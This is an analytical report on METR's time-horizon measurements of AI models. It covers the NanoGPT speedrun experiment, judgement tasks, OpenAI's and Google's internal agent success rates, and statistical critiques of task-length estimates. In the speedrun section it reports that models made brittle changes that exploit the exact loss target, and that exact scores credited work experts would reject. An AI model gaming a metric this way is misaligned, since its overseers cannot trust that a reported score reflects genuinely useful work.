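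GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them combinations of a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the models' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". He liked some of them, especially GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which saved about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 had found that opportunity by measuring how long each step took. He would reject other changes as brittle, such as freezing part of the network just before the loss reached the target, which exploits the exact target and would be of little use in training other models.

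The maintainer estimated that only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's would be fit to merge. Counting only those parts would lower the upper bounds on their expenditure horizons to about $2,250 and $1,250. The exact score counted work that an expert wouldn't accept, as the tests on SWE-bench Verified did.

METR explains the models' early progress and later stagnation by comparing them to apple picking. A model that can reach only the low branches quickly picks what is there and then finds almost nothing, however long it continues. Running the same model again doesn't double the harvest, because the second run finds the same apples. Volunteers had also used AI to produce at least one of the first 78 records, so earlier AI systems had already picked some of the apples before METR began.

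The results apply only to models working alone. A researcher who chooses the ideas and has a model test them might do better than either would alone, but METR didn't measure this. METR also tested nothing newer than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, leaving out Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes. Anthropic claims that Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends, which would help on this kind of problem.

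### When the models knew the later records

METR had first tried starting from record 12, set in November 2024. It dropped those runs because the models knew about later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named value embeddings, the change behind record 14. GPT-5.5 didn't mention any records, but several of its changes closely resembled those in later records.

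METR thinks the models did much better on these runs than they would have without that knowledge. None of the models knew of any records after number 78 when METR asked, so the main experiment is a cleaner test of whether they can find new improvements.

The score is equally exact at record 12 and record 78, so the contrast suggests that training overlap can make a large difference on a precisely scored problem. It doesn't show how large, because early improvements were also easier for people. Before record 19, each 1% improvement cost about $200, mostly because contributors could borrow known techniques. To separate the effect of memory from that of easier ideas, METR would also need to test, from record 12, a model trained before the later records appeared.

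### Feedback that doesn't suggest the next step

Models working on the speedrun made little progress even though they had a complete goal, an automatic score and as much feedback as their budget allowed. Unlike models working on *MirrorCode*, they lacked feedback that suggested what to do next. When a rebuilt program fails a test in *MirrorCode*, the model can see which output is wrong and look for the cause. In the speedrun, a model whose training run takes 85.5 seconds learns that its change didn't help, but not which other change would.

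Models have done well on RE-Bench, which also has a task about speeding up a training script, so they can do optimisation work. The speedrun is harder because volunteers had already found 78 improvements, and they too had trouble finding good ideas.

Slow experiments could make progress even harder, but the speedrun is a poor test of this because each training run takes less than two minutes, which is partly why METR chose it. METR notes that the effect of a change to how a frontier model is trained may be clear only after millions of dollars of computing. A model working on that problem could be scored as exactly as on the speedrun but have time for only a few attempts.

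## METR's November 2026 tests: longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

The speedrun gave models an exact score for every experiment but no hint about what to try next. Much research lacks even a score, because it can take months to find out whether an idea was good, and experts may still disagree. In its update of 20 November 2026, METR tested publicly available models on some work of this kind and on tasks much longer than those in its original suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) presents the results as evidence about the acceleration of AI research and development.

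Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The summary gives no sample sizes and no time horizons for individual models, so it doesn't show how large the difference was.

### Why METR needed longer tasks

TH2, the new version of METR's suite, adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in TH1.1. The January revision had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026), but the best models soon outgrew it. TH1.1 can reliably measure horizons of up to 16 hours. If a model has a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, it should succeed in about 37% of its attempts at a 30-hour task, about the longest in TH1.1. METR would need tasks of about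 80 hours, or two working weeks, for the model to fail four times out of five.

The reported doubling time is about 3.6 months, compared with the four months that MIT Technology Review gives for the earlier plot. A horizon grows about tenfold in a year at the first rate and eightfold at the second. At either rate, the best horizon would grow from 16 to 30 hours in less than four months.

Longer tasks make METR rely more on estimates of how long people take. When it had no reliable human times for a task in the earlier suite, METR used experts' estimates or the times people took when checking that the task worked. The lengths of the new long tasks are also estimates.

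Overestimating the length of only the longest tasks would make progress look faster than it is, because only the newest models complete many of them. If the best horizon really grew from 8 to 80 hours in a year, its doubling time would be 3.6 months. If METR overestimated the length of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the horizon would appear to reach 160 hours, with a doubling time of 2.8 months.

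Some evidence suggests that the trend is more robust than this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but it could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks. Nguyen and Fithian advise reading horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially when a suite gains longer tasks.

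### Designing evaluations for METR's staff

In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. A design can meet every obvious requirement, such as having clear instructions and a reliable scoring program, and still be worthless if it measures something METR already knows or is so easy that every model passes.

METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, but it also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 perform "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Both statements come from the same MIT Technology Review article, so the apparent conflict isn't a disagreement between reporters. Most likely, a design can be competent enough to clear the bar without being useful enough for METR to want to run it.

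If so, models got better at designing evaluations over the year without yet producing one that METR wanted. Whether a time horizon shows that improvement depends on the pass mark. If success means a useful evaluation, every model has a success rate of zero, and the data show only that the horizon is much shorter than the tasks. If success means clearing the bar, and "borderline" means that about half of Opus 5.5's designs do so, its horizon is about as long as a person would need to design an evaluation. Both pass marks apply to the same designs, just as METR compared test results with maintainers' decisions on the same patches.

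The strength of a zero result depends on how many designs the staff graded. If they graded ten independent designs and found none useful, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 30 designs the limit would be about 10%, and with 100 it would be 3%. Designs by the same model probably share weaknesses, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones.

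It would also help to know how many human-designed evaluations the staff would have called useful. These often have faults too, which is mostly why METR removed or changed 40% of its own original tasks in January. A capable newcomer might also do badly because, unlike METR's staff, they wouldn't know which ideas colleagues had already tried or what the organisation wants to find out.

In a fairer test, newcomers would get the same briefing as the models, and staff would grade all the designs without knowing who wrote them, much as maintainers did with the SWE-bench Verified patches. Without this comparison, the result shows that models fall short of what METR's staff want, but not that another person could do better with the same information.

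### Scoring philosophical arguments

The philosophy task did have a human comparison. Models scored philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Here the model has to judge someone else's work. An argument can be logically valid and still depend on a premise that few people would accept, or on a word that changes its meaning halfway through. To score the argument, the model has to notice the problem and decide how much it matters, and it can't run a test to settle the question.

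This task helps separate the effect of needing judgement from the effect of how a task is scored. The model's answer is itself a score, so once experts have supplied reference scores, a program can compare the two instantly. If METR scored the task this way, models did worse than people even though scoring was automatic. The models would still have lacked feedback while they worked and a complete statement of what makes one argument better than another.

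Task length is unlikely to be the reason either, because reading and scoring an argument probably takes a person minutes or hours, well within the best models' horizons on METR's software tasks. A model can therefore be worse than people at a short task and still complete software tasks that take a person days.

However, "worse than people" could mean a small gap or a large one. Philosophers disagree about arguments, so even two experts' scores won't match exactly. If the reference scores came from people with the same education and tastes as the human participants, those participants would also have had an advantage that has little to do with better reasoning.

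### Three explanations that predict the same gap

METR tested models on both kinds of task at about the same time, so the gap is less likely to come from comparing old models with new ones, or from two organisations running their tests differently. But the judgement tasks differ from the coding tasks in several ways at once.

MIT Technology Review points to training as an explanation. Reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but developers find it harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Suppose a developer trained a model on 10,000 attempts at designing an evaluation, and an expert needed half an hour to grade each one. Grading would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Automatic tests could check 10,000 attempts at a coding problem with almost no human time.

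The unclear goal and the lack of feedback would make these tasks harder even for a model that had practised them. Stricter grading could also account for part of the gap in evaluation design, as it did for the SWE-bench Verified patches. Lack of practice, a harder task and stricter grading would all make models do worse here, so the November results can't show how much each contributes.

Before the new tests, METR wrote on its tracker that AI abilities are uneven relative to people's and that it expected horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude below 16 hours is about one minute. METR also gives three reasons why a model with an eight-hour horizon couldn't automate every job: the task lengths are based on how long a newcomer would take, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity,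 and most jobs tend to involve other people and results that no algorithm can score. These reasons don't include how developers train the models, which is MIT Technology Review's explanation.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations. He wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and said a fuller understanding would need much more work. The shortfall fits all three explanations, so it doesn't favour any of them.

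Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Measuring a trend requires a fixed standard, but graders of evaluation designs may become more demanding as the designs improve. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" a bar also can't be measured in hours, so it can't be used to calculate a doubling time to compare with the time horizon's 3.6 months.

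### How research can speed up without better judgement

Earlier in November, METR claimed in a heavily redacted study that AI might be making AI progress at Anthropic twice as fast. This could be true even though models can't design a useful evaluation, because people can supply the judgement while models do other parts of the work. Suppose judgement takes 40% of the time in a research project, and models don't help with it but make the other 60% six times faster. The project then takes 40% plus 10% of the original time, so it finishes twice as fast. If models did their share instantly, the project would still be only 2.5 times as fast.

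How far such a speed-up can go therefore depends on how much of real research resembles the coding tasks rather than the judgement tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two days before METR's update, covers work that OpenAI's own researchers give to AI agents. It estimates that agents succeed on their own in 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The best models' horizons on METR's original suite would predict a much higher rate.

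## Research tasks delegated to agents inside OpenAI and Google

A model with a 16-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length should complete about 82% of tasks of two to four hours and 71% of tasks of four to eight hours. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% and 35% of its researchers' tasks in these ranges, respectively, on their own. The researchers assigned these tasks because they wanted the results, so the tasks can include the vague requests and broken tools that METR tries to keep out of its suite. But the researchers also chose which tasks to hand over and could step in at any time, so the percentages are harder to interpret than a benchmark score.

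### How OpenAI counted successes

In a September report covering January to July, OpenAI examined tasks that members of its research organisation had given to coding agents, which write code, run commands and start experiments. An "agentic classifier", itself an AI system, judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which it could establish what had happened, and left out those whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. It also dropped any point on its graph based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

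"Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so many of the "research tasks" are probably ordinary engineering.

OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a human would need, and these estimates seem to come from the classifier too. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also describes the time bands in the November report as based on estimated human effort. By contrast, METR has timed people on many of its shorter tasks.

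Leaving out uncertain outcomes could distort the success rate a lot. Suppose the classifier labelled a fifth of the tasks as uncertain and 46% of the rest as successful. The true success rate for all the tasks could then be anywhere from 37% to 57%. It would probably be in the lower half of that range if most of the uncertain tasks needed judgement.

OpenAI's November report has more detail, a longer time series and an updated method, according to Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Its main figures count only tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

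| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This standard is strict, because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report involved at least one intervention.

### Monitoring a training run and writing inference code

Success varied even more between types of work than between lengths. OpenAI gives rates for monitoring training runs, launching them and writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers. A Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), adds two more from the same report:

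| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

Monitoring is easy to split into parts. Someone who watches a training run for eight hours mostly repeats the same short check, and each check depends little on earlier ones. METR would probably treat this as a short task done many times, so success at a long monitoring job is weak evidence that an agent can manage a long project.

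The low rate for inference code is more surprising, because a program can often test such code by comparing its output with that of an older version and measuring its speed. If a checkable result were enough, inference code should be one of the agents' better categories. The rate is probably only 25% because inference code has to work with a large body of private software and specialised hardware, which the model knows much less well than public code. The models in METR's experiment on its own code had a similar problem.

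Inference tasks may also be longer than monitoring tasks, but they would have to be about 16 times as long for length alone to explain the fall from 79% to 25%. This assumes that the log-odds of success drop by 0.6 with each doubling of task length. With the shallower slope that OpenAI's October figures imply, they would have to be 39 times as long.

### From two percentages to a time horizon

OpenAI's two October success rates can be roughly converted into a time horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of each band is the geometric mean of its ends, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter band and 5.7 hours for the longer one. The midpoints are exactly one doubling apart.

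The log-odds of success are ln(0.46/0.54) = −0.16 at 2.8 hours and ln(0.35/0.65) = −0.62 at 5.7 hours, so they fall by 0.46 per doubling of task length. The success rate therefore reaches 50% at 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or about 2.2 hours. It reaches 80% another 1.39/0.46 = 3.0 doublings below that, at about 16 minutes.

METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview is at least 16 hours, more than seven times the 2.2 hours. OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, so a comparison using the same models would probably show a larger gap.

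A line through two points always fits them perfectly, so nothing in this calculation tests whether the line is right. The 50% horizon is fairly safe because it lies close to the shorter band. The 80% horizon is ten times shorter than any task length used in the fit, and small errors in the percentages change it enormously:

| Success on 2–4 and 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
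| 46% and 35% (reported) | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 49% and 32% | 2.7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 43% and 38% | 1.1 hours | 39 seconds |

Classifier mistakes would also affect the two horizons differently. Suppose the classifier mislabeled 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes. A true success rate of 80% would appear as 74%, but a true rate of 50% would still appear as 50%. Correcting OpenAI's October figures for such errors would leave the 50% horizon at 2.2 hours but raise the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes.

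The same conversion for March gives a 50% horizon of 51 minutes and an 80% horizon of 13 minutes. The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That doubling time is within the range METR has found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon grew by only about 30%.

These growth rates differ because agents improved more on the longer tasks. The odds of success rose 3.6-fold for tasks of four to eight hours and 2.9-fold for tasks of two to four hours, so the line became flatter, which puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. Since a few percentage points can move the 80% horizon from under a minute to 42 minutes, its slow growth here is very weak evidence that agents have stopped becoming more reliable. Success rates for tasks under an hour would be much better evidence.

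### Google's nine minutes

Google published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Naam estimates the 80% horizon for work inside Google at about nine minutes. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show whether that horizon is growing.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though it finds that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. An 80% horizon of a few minutes is consistent with both findings, since agents that can reliably do only small pieces of a project still need someone to assign and combine the pieces.

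In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi complains that he often couldn't tell what the scores in Google's report meant, and that Google switched between older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. Such selective reporting would be a reason to distrust a long time horizon, but this one is short, and Google had little to gain from understating it.

### Where the ratios of 33 and 41 come from

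Naam argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He estimates that OpenAI's internal time horizon at 80% success is 16 minutes, and that benchmark-based horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

This matches the two-point conversion by coincidence. Naam began with a lower figure and raised it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He mentions adjusting only the OpenAI figure, so the difference between OpenAI's 16 minutes and Google's nine may not reflect a difference between the companies' agents.

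His adjustment is reasonable because impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of requests were impossible whatever their length, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Counting only possible tasks would raise the two-point estimates from 2.2 to 3.5 hours at 50% and from 16 to 34 minutes at 80%. METR's suite has few impossible tasks because METR removes or repairs those it finds.

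The benchmark horizons in Naam's ratios are less certain. They work out to 8.8 hours (33 times 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours (41 times nine minutes). Naam inferred both from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score, and METR measured neither. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon roughly doubled with every five extra ECI points, so a model's score can be used to guess the horizon METR would find.

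The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, for Mythos Preview. His extrapolation from there to 8.8 hours is modest, since it requires a little more than one further doubling, or between five and six ECI points. At a doubling time of four months, the best horizon would have grown that much in about four and a half months, and more time than that had passed by October.

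Naam also cites Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the best available models can complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. If that is a 50% horizon, dividing it by the usual factor of four to six gives an 80% horizon of 5 to 10 hours, which agrees with Naam's estimate. But both estimates assume that the relation between a capability index and METR's horizons continues beyond the range in which METR has measured it, so both could easily be wrong for the same reason.

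An error of five ECI points would halve or double Naam's ratios. Using only the four-hour time horizon that METR measured would give ratios of 15 for OpenAI and 27 for Google. These are probably too low, since they compare an older model on the benchmark with newer ones at work, but the gap is still large without the index.

Comparing horizons at 80% success also makes the gap look larger than comparing them at 50%. The 50% horizon is usually four to six times the 80% horizon, so if the benchmark horizon at 80% is 8.8 hours, the 50% horizon would be 35 to 53 hours. That is 16 to 24 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data, compared with 33 times at 80%. Agents at OpenAI sometimes fail short tasks and sometimes complete long ones, so their success rate falls less steeply with task length than METR's average slope would predict.

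A ratio of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. OpenAI's agents in October 2026 would then be about as reliable on delegated work as the best models were on METR's suite in early 2025. This fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out around then and had a 50% horizon of one hour, which implies an 80% horizon of 10 to 15 minutes.

Naam thinks the lag is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon increased much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. He may be right, but four months of data on such a fragile measure are too little to show it, and the 50% horizon seems to have grown at close to METR's rate.

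### What researchers hand over

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks, but OpenAI's researchers gave their agents different tasks in October than in March. The company warned that this change may explain part of the agents' improvement, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026).

The warning matters because OpenAI's September report shows that agents did much more monitoring and technical help between January and August. These two kinds of work have the highest success rates. If half of all tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the average success rate would be 52% at October's rates. If monitoring grew to three quarters, the average would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the models.

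However, a shift between these types of work is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Even if every two-to-four-hour task in March had been inference code, applying October's rate for that work would have put March's overall rate for these tasks at 25%, slightly above the actual 23%. This check is rough because OpenAI's rates by type of work appear to cover tasks of all lengths, and the rates for two-to-four-hour tasks may be lower.

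Changes in delegation could also hide progress. OpenAI found that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. If they also gave agents harder tasks of the same length, the change in success rate would understate how much the models had improved. Rerunning the March tasks with the October models would remove both problems.

Researchers also keep some work for themselves. Very little of the text agents produced was high-level planning, and staff told OpenAI that people were still better at choosing research directions and judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. Almost all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came from people, although some pretraining researchers developed ideas for the later model in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Agents would probably do worse on a random sample of all research work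 than on the tasks researchers chose to give them, which would make Naam's ratios too small as a comparison with research in general.

For very short tasks, the bias may be in the opposite direction. A researcher who can fix something in five minutes may not bother to explain it to an agent, and may delegate only the small problems that look awkward. Agents would then have a low success rate on short tasks because the easy ones were never delegated, and this would shorten the 80% horizon in particular.

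Cheap access to agents could have a similar effect. In October the median researcher's agent use was worth about $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at their busiest. Someone with that many agents can give a few of them tasks that are unlikely to succeed. A low success rate on such tasks partly reflects how little the researcher loses when an agent fails.

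### When researchers step in

If a success must involve no intervention, the success rate can also depend on how many agents each researcher supervises. A researcher watching one agent may correct it at the first odd step, even if it would have recovered by itself. The same researcher with eight agents will interrupt each one less. The share of tasks completed without help could therefore rise because people are paying less attention.

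A task that needed help isn't necessarily a failure, since the agent may have completed it after a researcher answered a question or pointed out a mistake. *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (Udinmwen, 2026) counts such tasks as failures when it uses the 25% figure for inference code to say that agents fail 75% of those tasks.

If half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still involved an intervention in October, the total success rate in that band would be 70%, because agents completed 35% of all its tasks without one. That is almost exactly the rate expected from a 16-hour horizon. The share of successes that involved an intervention has probably fallen since the September report, so 70% is likely too high.

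The fairest way to score an assisted task depends on why the researcher stepped in. If the original request didn't say which dataset to use, the researcher who supplies it is only completing the task description, and METR would have included that information from the start. If the researcher finds a bug that the agent has spent an hour looking for, the agent has failed at the hard part. OpenAI's rule doesn't count either task as a success, so its success rates understate what agents can do with complete instructions. Counting every assisted task as a success would be too generous, because METR's models get no help.

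Researchers evidently find the agents useful despite the failures. OpenAI asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep access to the best coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, and the respondents' employer sells the product. But delegating a task can be worthwhile even with a low success rate. If an agent has a 46% chance of completing a three-hour task and the researcher spends 15 minutes writing the request and checking the result, delegating it saves over an hour on average.

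### Whose three hours?

The objection that could shrink Naam's ratios most is that the human times may not be comparable. Kwa and colleagues timed newcomers, while OpenAI's estimates may be of how long its own researchers would take, and they know the code, the tools and what colleagues have already tried. A task that takes one of these researchers three hours could take a newcomer days.

Naam estimates that newcomers take up to ten times as long as insiders, which is too little to explain a ratio of 33. In METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. At that rate, a task that takes an OpenAI insider 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and 4.8 hours. Naam's benchmark figure of 8.8 hours would still be about two to seven times as long.

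Impossible requests can't simply explain the remaining gap, because Naam has already adjusted for them. Unnecessary interventions, the missing easy tasks, an error of a few ECI points, or a real weakness at messy work could explain it. The gap is too small for the available data to distinguish between these explanations.

However, OpenAI describes the times only as what "a human" would need. An AI classifier estimates them from the requests, and its estimates may be for an employee or for a competent programmer who has never seen the code. If they are for the newcomer, OpenAI's task lengths are already comparable with METR's, and context explains none of Naam's ratio. OpenAI could settle this by timing both its own researchers and outside contractors on a few dozen of the tasks and comparing the results with the classifier's estimates.

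## How much of the difference could come from the measurement

A model's horizon on OpenAI's tasks could change by a factor of 5 to 18 depending only on whether the task lengths describe the hours insiders need or the hours newcomers need. Every suite depends on choices like this, so two suites could give a model very different horizons even if it were equally good at both kinds of work.

Modest changes in success rate can also produce large gaps in time horizon, because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. If a model completes half of the tasks of a certain length, with the usual slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, raising its success rate at that length to 65% would double its horizon. Raising it to 88% would make the horizon ten times as long, and raising it to 97% would make it fifty times as long. The calculation is the same whether the extra successes come from a better model,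 a lower pass mark or a repaired scoring program.

### Who the baseliners were

METR typically had about four human attempts at each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian. Only successful attempts count toward a task's length, so the length can depend on one or two people. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of its own peers. Thomas Kwa, who wrote METR's January note, describes the baseliners as skilled professionals but acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. The direction of the bias therefore depends on who the baseliners are compared with, since METR's peers may be faster than an average programmer but slower than the researchers whose work OpenAI measured.

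ErnestScribbler's November reanalysis estimates that horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's baseliners as a group were too fast or too slow by as much as individuals typically differ. METR's March note implies nearly the same spread, since it puts the typical error for a single baseline at a factor of about 2.2.

Errors that vary randomly from task to task affect horizon estimates much less than errors shared across tasks. METR's typical error for an estimated task length is a factor of 2.9, but the average of 31 independent estimates would be off by only about 20%. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%.

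Leaving out people's failed attempts makes horizons too short. Suppose two people finish a task in two and eight hours, and a third gives up after eight. METR would take the geometric mean of the two successes and call it a four-hour task. If the third person would have needed at least eight hours, the mean for all three is at least five. Counting failures raised horizons by 28% to 47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. The true correction may be smaller, because some people gave up for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty.

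None of this changes the trend much, because doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. Kwa adds that METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If METR overestimated the longest tasks twofold relative to the shortest, with the error growing steadily in between, the doubling time would change by only about 8%. Kwa's colleague Tom Cunningham has pointed out that the recent acceleration is less certain, because it depends on long tasks that mostly have no baselines.

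In a comment on Transformer, the site that published his article, Witkin says that many horizons in METR's comparison of domains also come from annotators' guesses, so similar trends on those benchmarks don't confirm each other. He is right about the trends, but the same argument makes gaps between suites harder to dismiss, because annotators' errors can create a gap only if they differ between suites. If annotators overestimate task lengths by the same factor on two suites, both horizons are too long but the ratio between them is correct.

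The largest such difference is probably between newcomers and insiders. The blog post *Two red-team critiques of METR's research on long tasks* argues that METR should use tasks with as much context as ordinary development work, and time people who already know that context. This would make METR's horizons easier to compare with results from inside a company, but it would also make each baseline harder to get, since few people know any particular codebase well.

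### Why the longest tasks tend to look too long

Random errors in estimates of task length systematically make the tasks rated longest seem longer than they are. For example, if 100 tasks each take exactly eight hours and someone guesses the length of each, any guesses of 20 hours or more will be overestimates, and those tasks will appear to be the longest in the suite. A model that passes them will seem to have completed 20-hour tasks.

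In its March note, METR tries to measure this effect with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR can't remove the errors from its task lengths, so it added more, creating 200 data sets at each of several levels of extra noise. It recalculated the horizons to see how they changed as the noise grew, then extended that trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise.

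An extrapolation lowered Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, but it is very uncertain. Adding as much noise as the data already contained sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. METR's overall guess for the best models is a reduction of about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

METR also tried several other changes to the calculation for Opus 4.6:

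| Change | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 12 hours |
| Count no task as longer than 8 hours | 10 to 11 hours |
| Count every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use the same slope for all models | about 8 hours 20 minutes |
| Adjust for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only private tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Use only private tasks and adjust for noise | 5 hours 20 minutes |

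Leaving out the 34 public tasks and keeping only the private ones changes most models' horizons by only 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. This drop is almost entirely due to Opus 4.6's high scores on RE-Bench, whose remaining five tasks are all public. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which Opus 4.5 never completed. A handful of tasks can therefore affect a model's horizon more than the choice of statistical method does.

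Every change in the table lowers the horizon. The estimate in the last row is less than half the published figure, but still inside METR's 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours.

### How easy tasks affect a 12-hour horizon

Surprisingly, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon would fall from 12 to nine hours if it had passed every short task. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there are so improbable under a steep curve that a flatter one fits better. The flatter curve crosses 50% later because METR's suite has no tasks longer than about 30 hours to constrain the other end. Without the short failures, the curve is steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

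METR tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on that family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, so estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information.

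The 80% horizon is even less certain than these figures suggest. Jonas Moss (2026) argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a model might complete a typical ten-minute task nearly every time and still fail more than a fifth of all ten-minute tasks. METR's corrections move the estimate in the opposite direction.

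Part of the disagreement comes from how each side treats the human times. Moss's result depends on the recorded times being accurate. If they are noisy, some tasks that appear equally long are not, which makes difficulty look more variable than it is. Until someone resolves this, gaps between 80% horizons, such as Naam's ratios of 33 and 41, are weaker evidence than gaps between 50% horizons.

### Equal ratios of time, unequal steps in difficulty

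Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces that can be steep in one range and flat in another. They didn't let the curve slope downwards, since longer tasks shouldn't be easier on average.

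The analysis combined the spline with item response theory, which gives each AI system one ability score and each task one difficulty score. A task's estimated difficulty depends partly on how long it takes humans and partly on which systems completed it. Related tasks can also be harder or easier as a group. The fitting program uses the spline to improve its estimates of difficulty and ability, uses those estimates to redraw the spline, and repeats.

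The method also accounts for how similar repeated attempts are. In 83% of cases, all of a system's attempts at a task had the same result, whereas independent attempts would have all agreed in about 60%. Running a model eight times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of eight tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian tested their model on task families left out of the fit. It predicted the results better than a straight line did on all 12 of their measures. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, because difficulty is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the flat range has little effect on Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon.

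Measurement could have a large effect on comparisons with suites where horizons are only minutes long. In METR's 2025 study, a model with a 100-minute horizon on software would have a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes on computer use, a difference of 40 to 100 times. If 30-minute tasks were no harder than 2-minute tasks, only the steps from 1 to 2 minutes and from 30 to 100 minutes would count toward the difference, which would shrink to 3 to 7 times.

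This allowance is generous, because the stretch isn't perfectly flat and Nguyen and Fithian found it on METR's tasks, not computer-use tasks. The horizons would still be correct as human times. But a horizon 40 times as long doesn't have to mean an enormous difference in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian also rescaled their ability scores and plotted them on METR's chart. The scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a more accurate record of models' ability than of their time horizons in human hours.

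METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so nobody knows the curve's shape beyond that point. It could flatten again, in which case completing a task that takes several weeks would be only slightly more impressive than completing one that takes several days, or it could become much steeper.

### Which tasks happen to be in the suite

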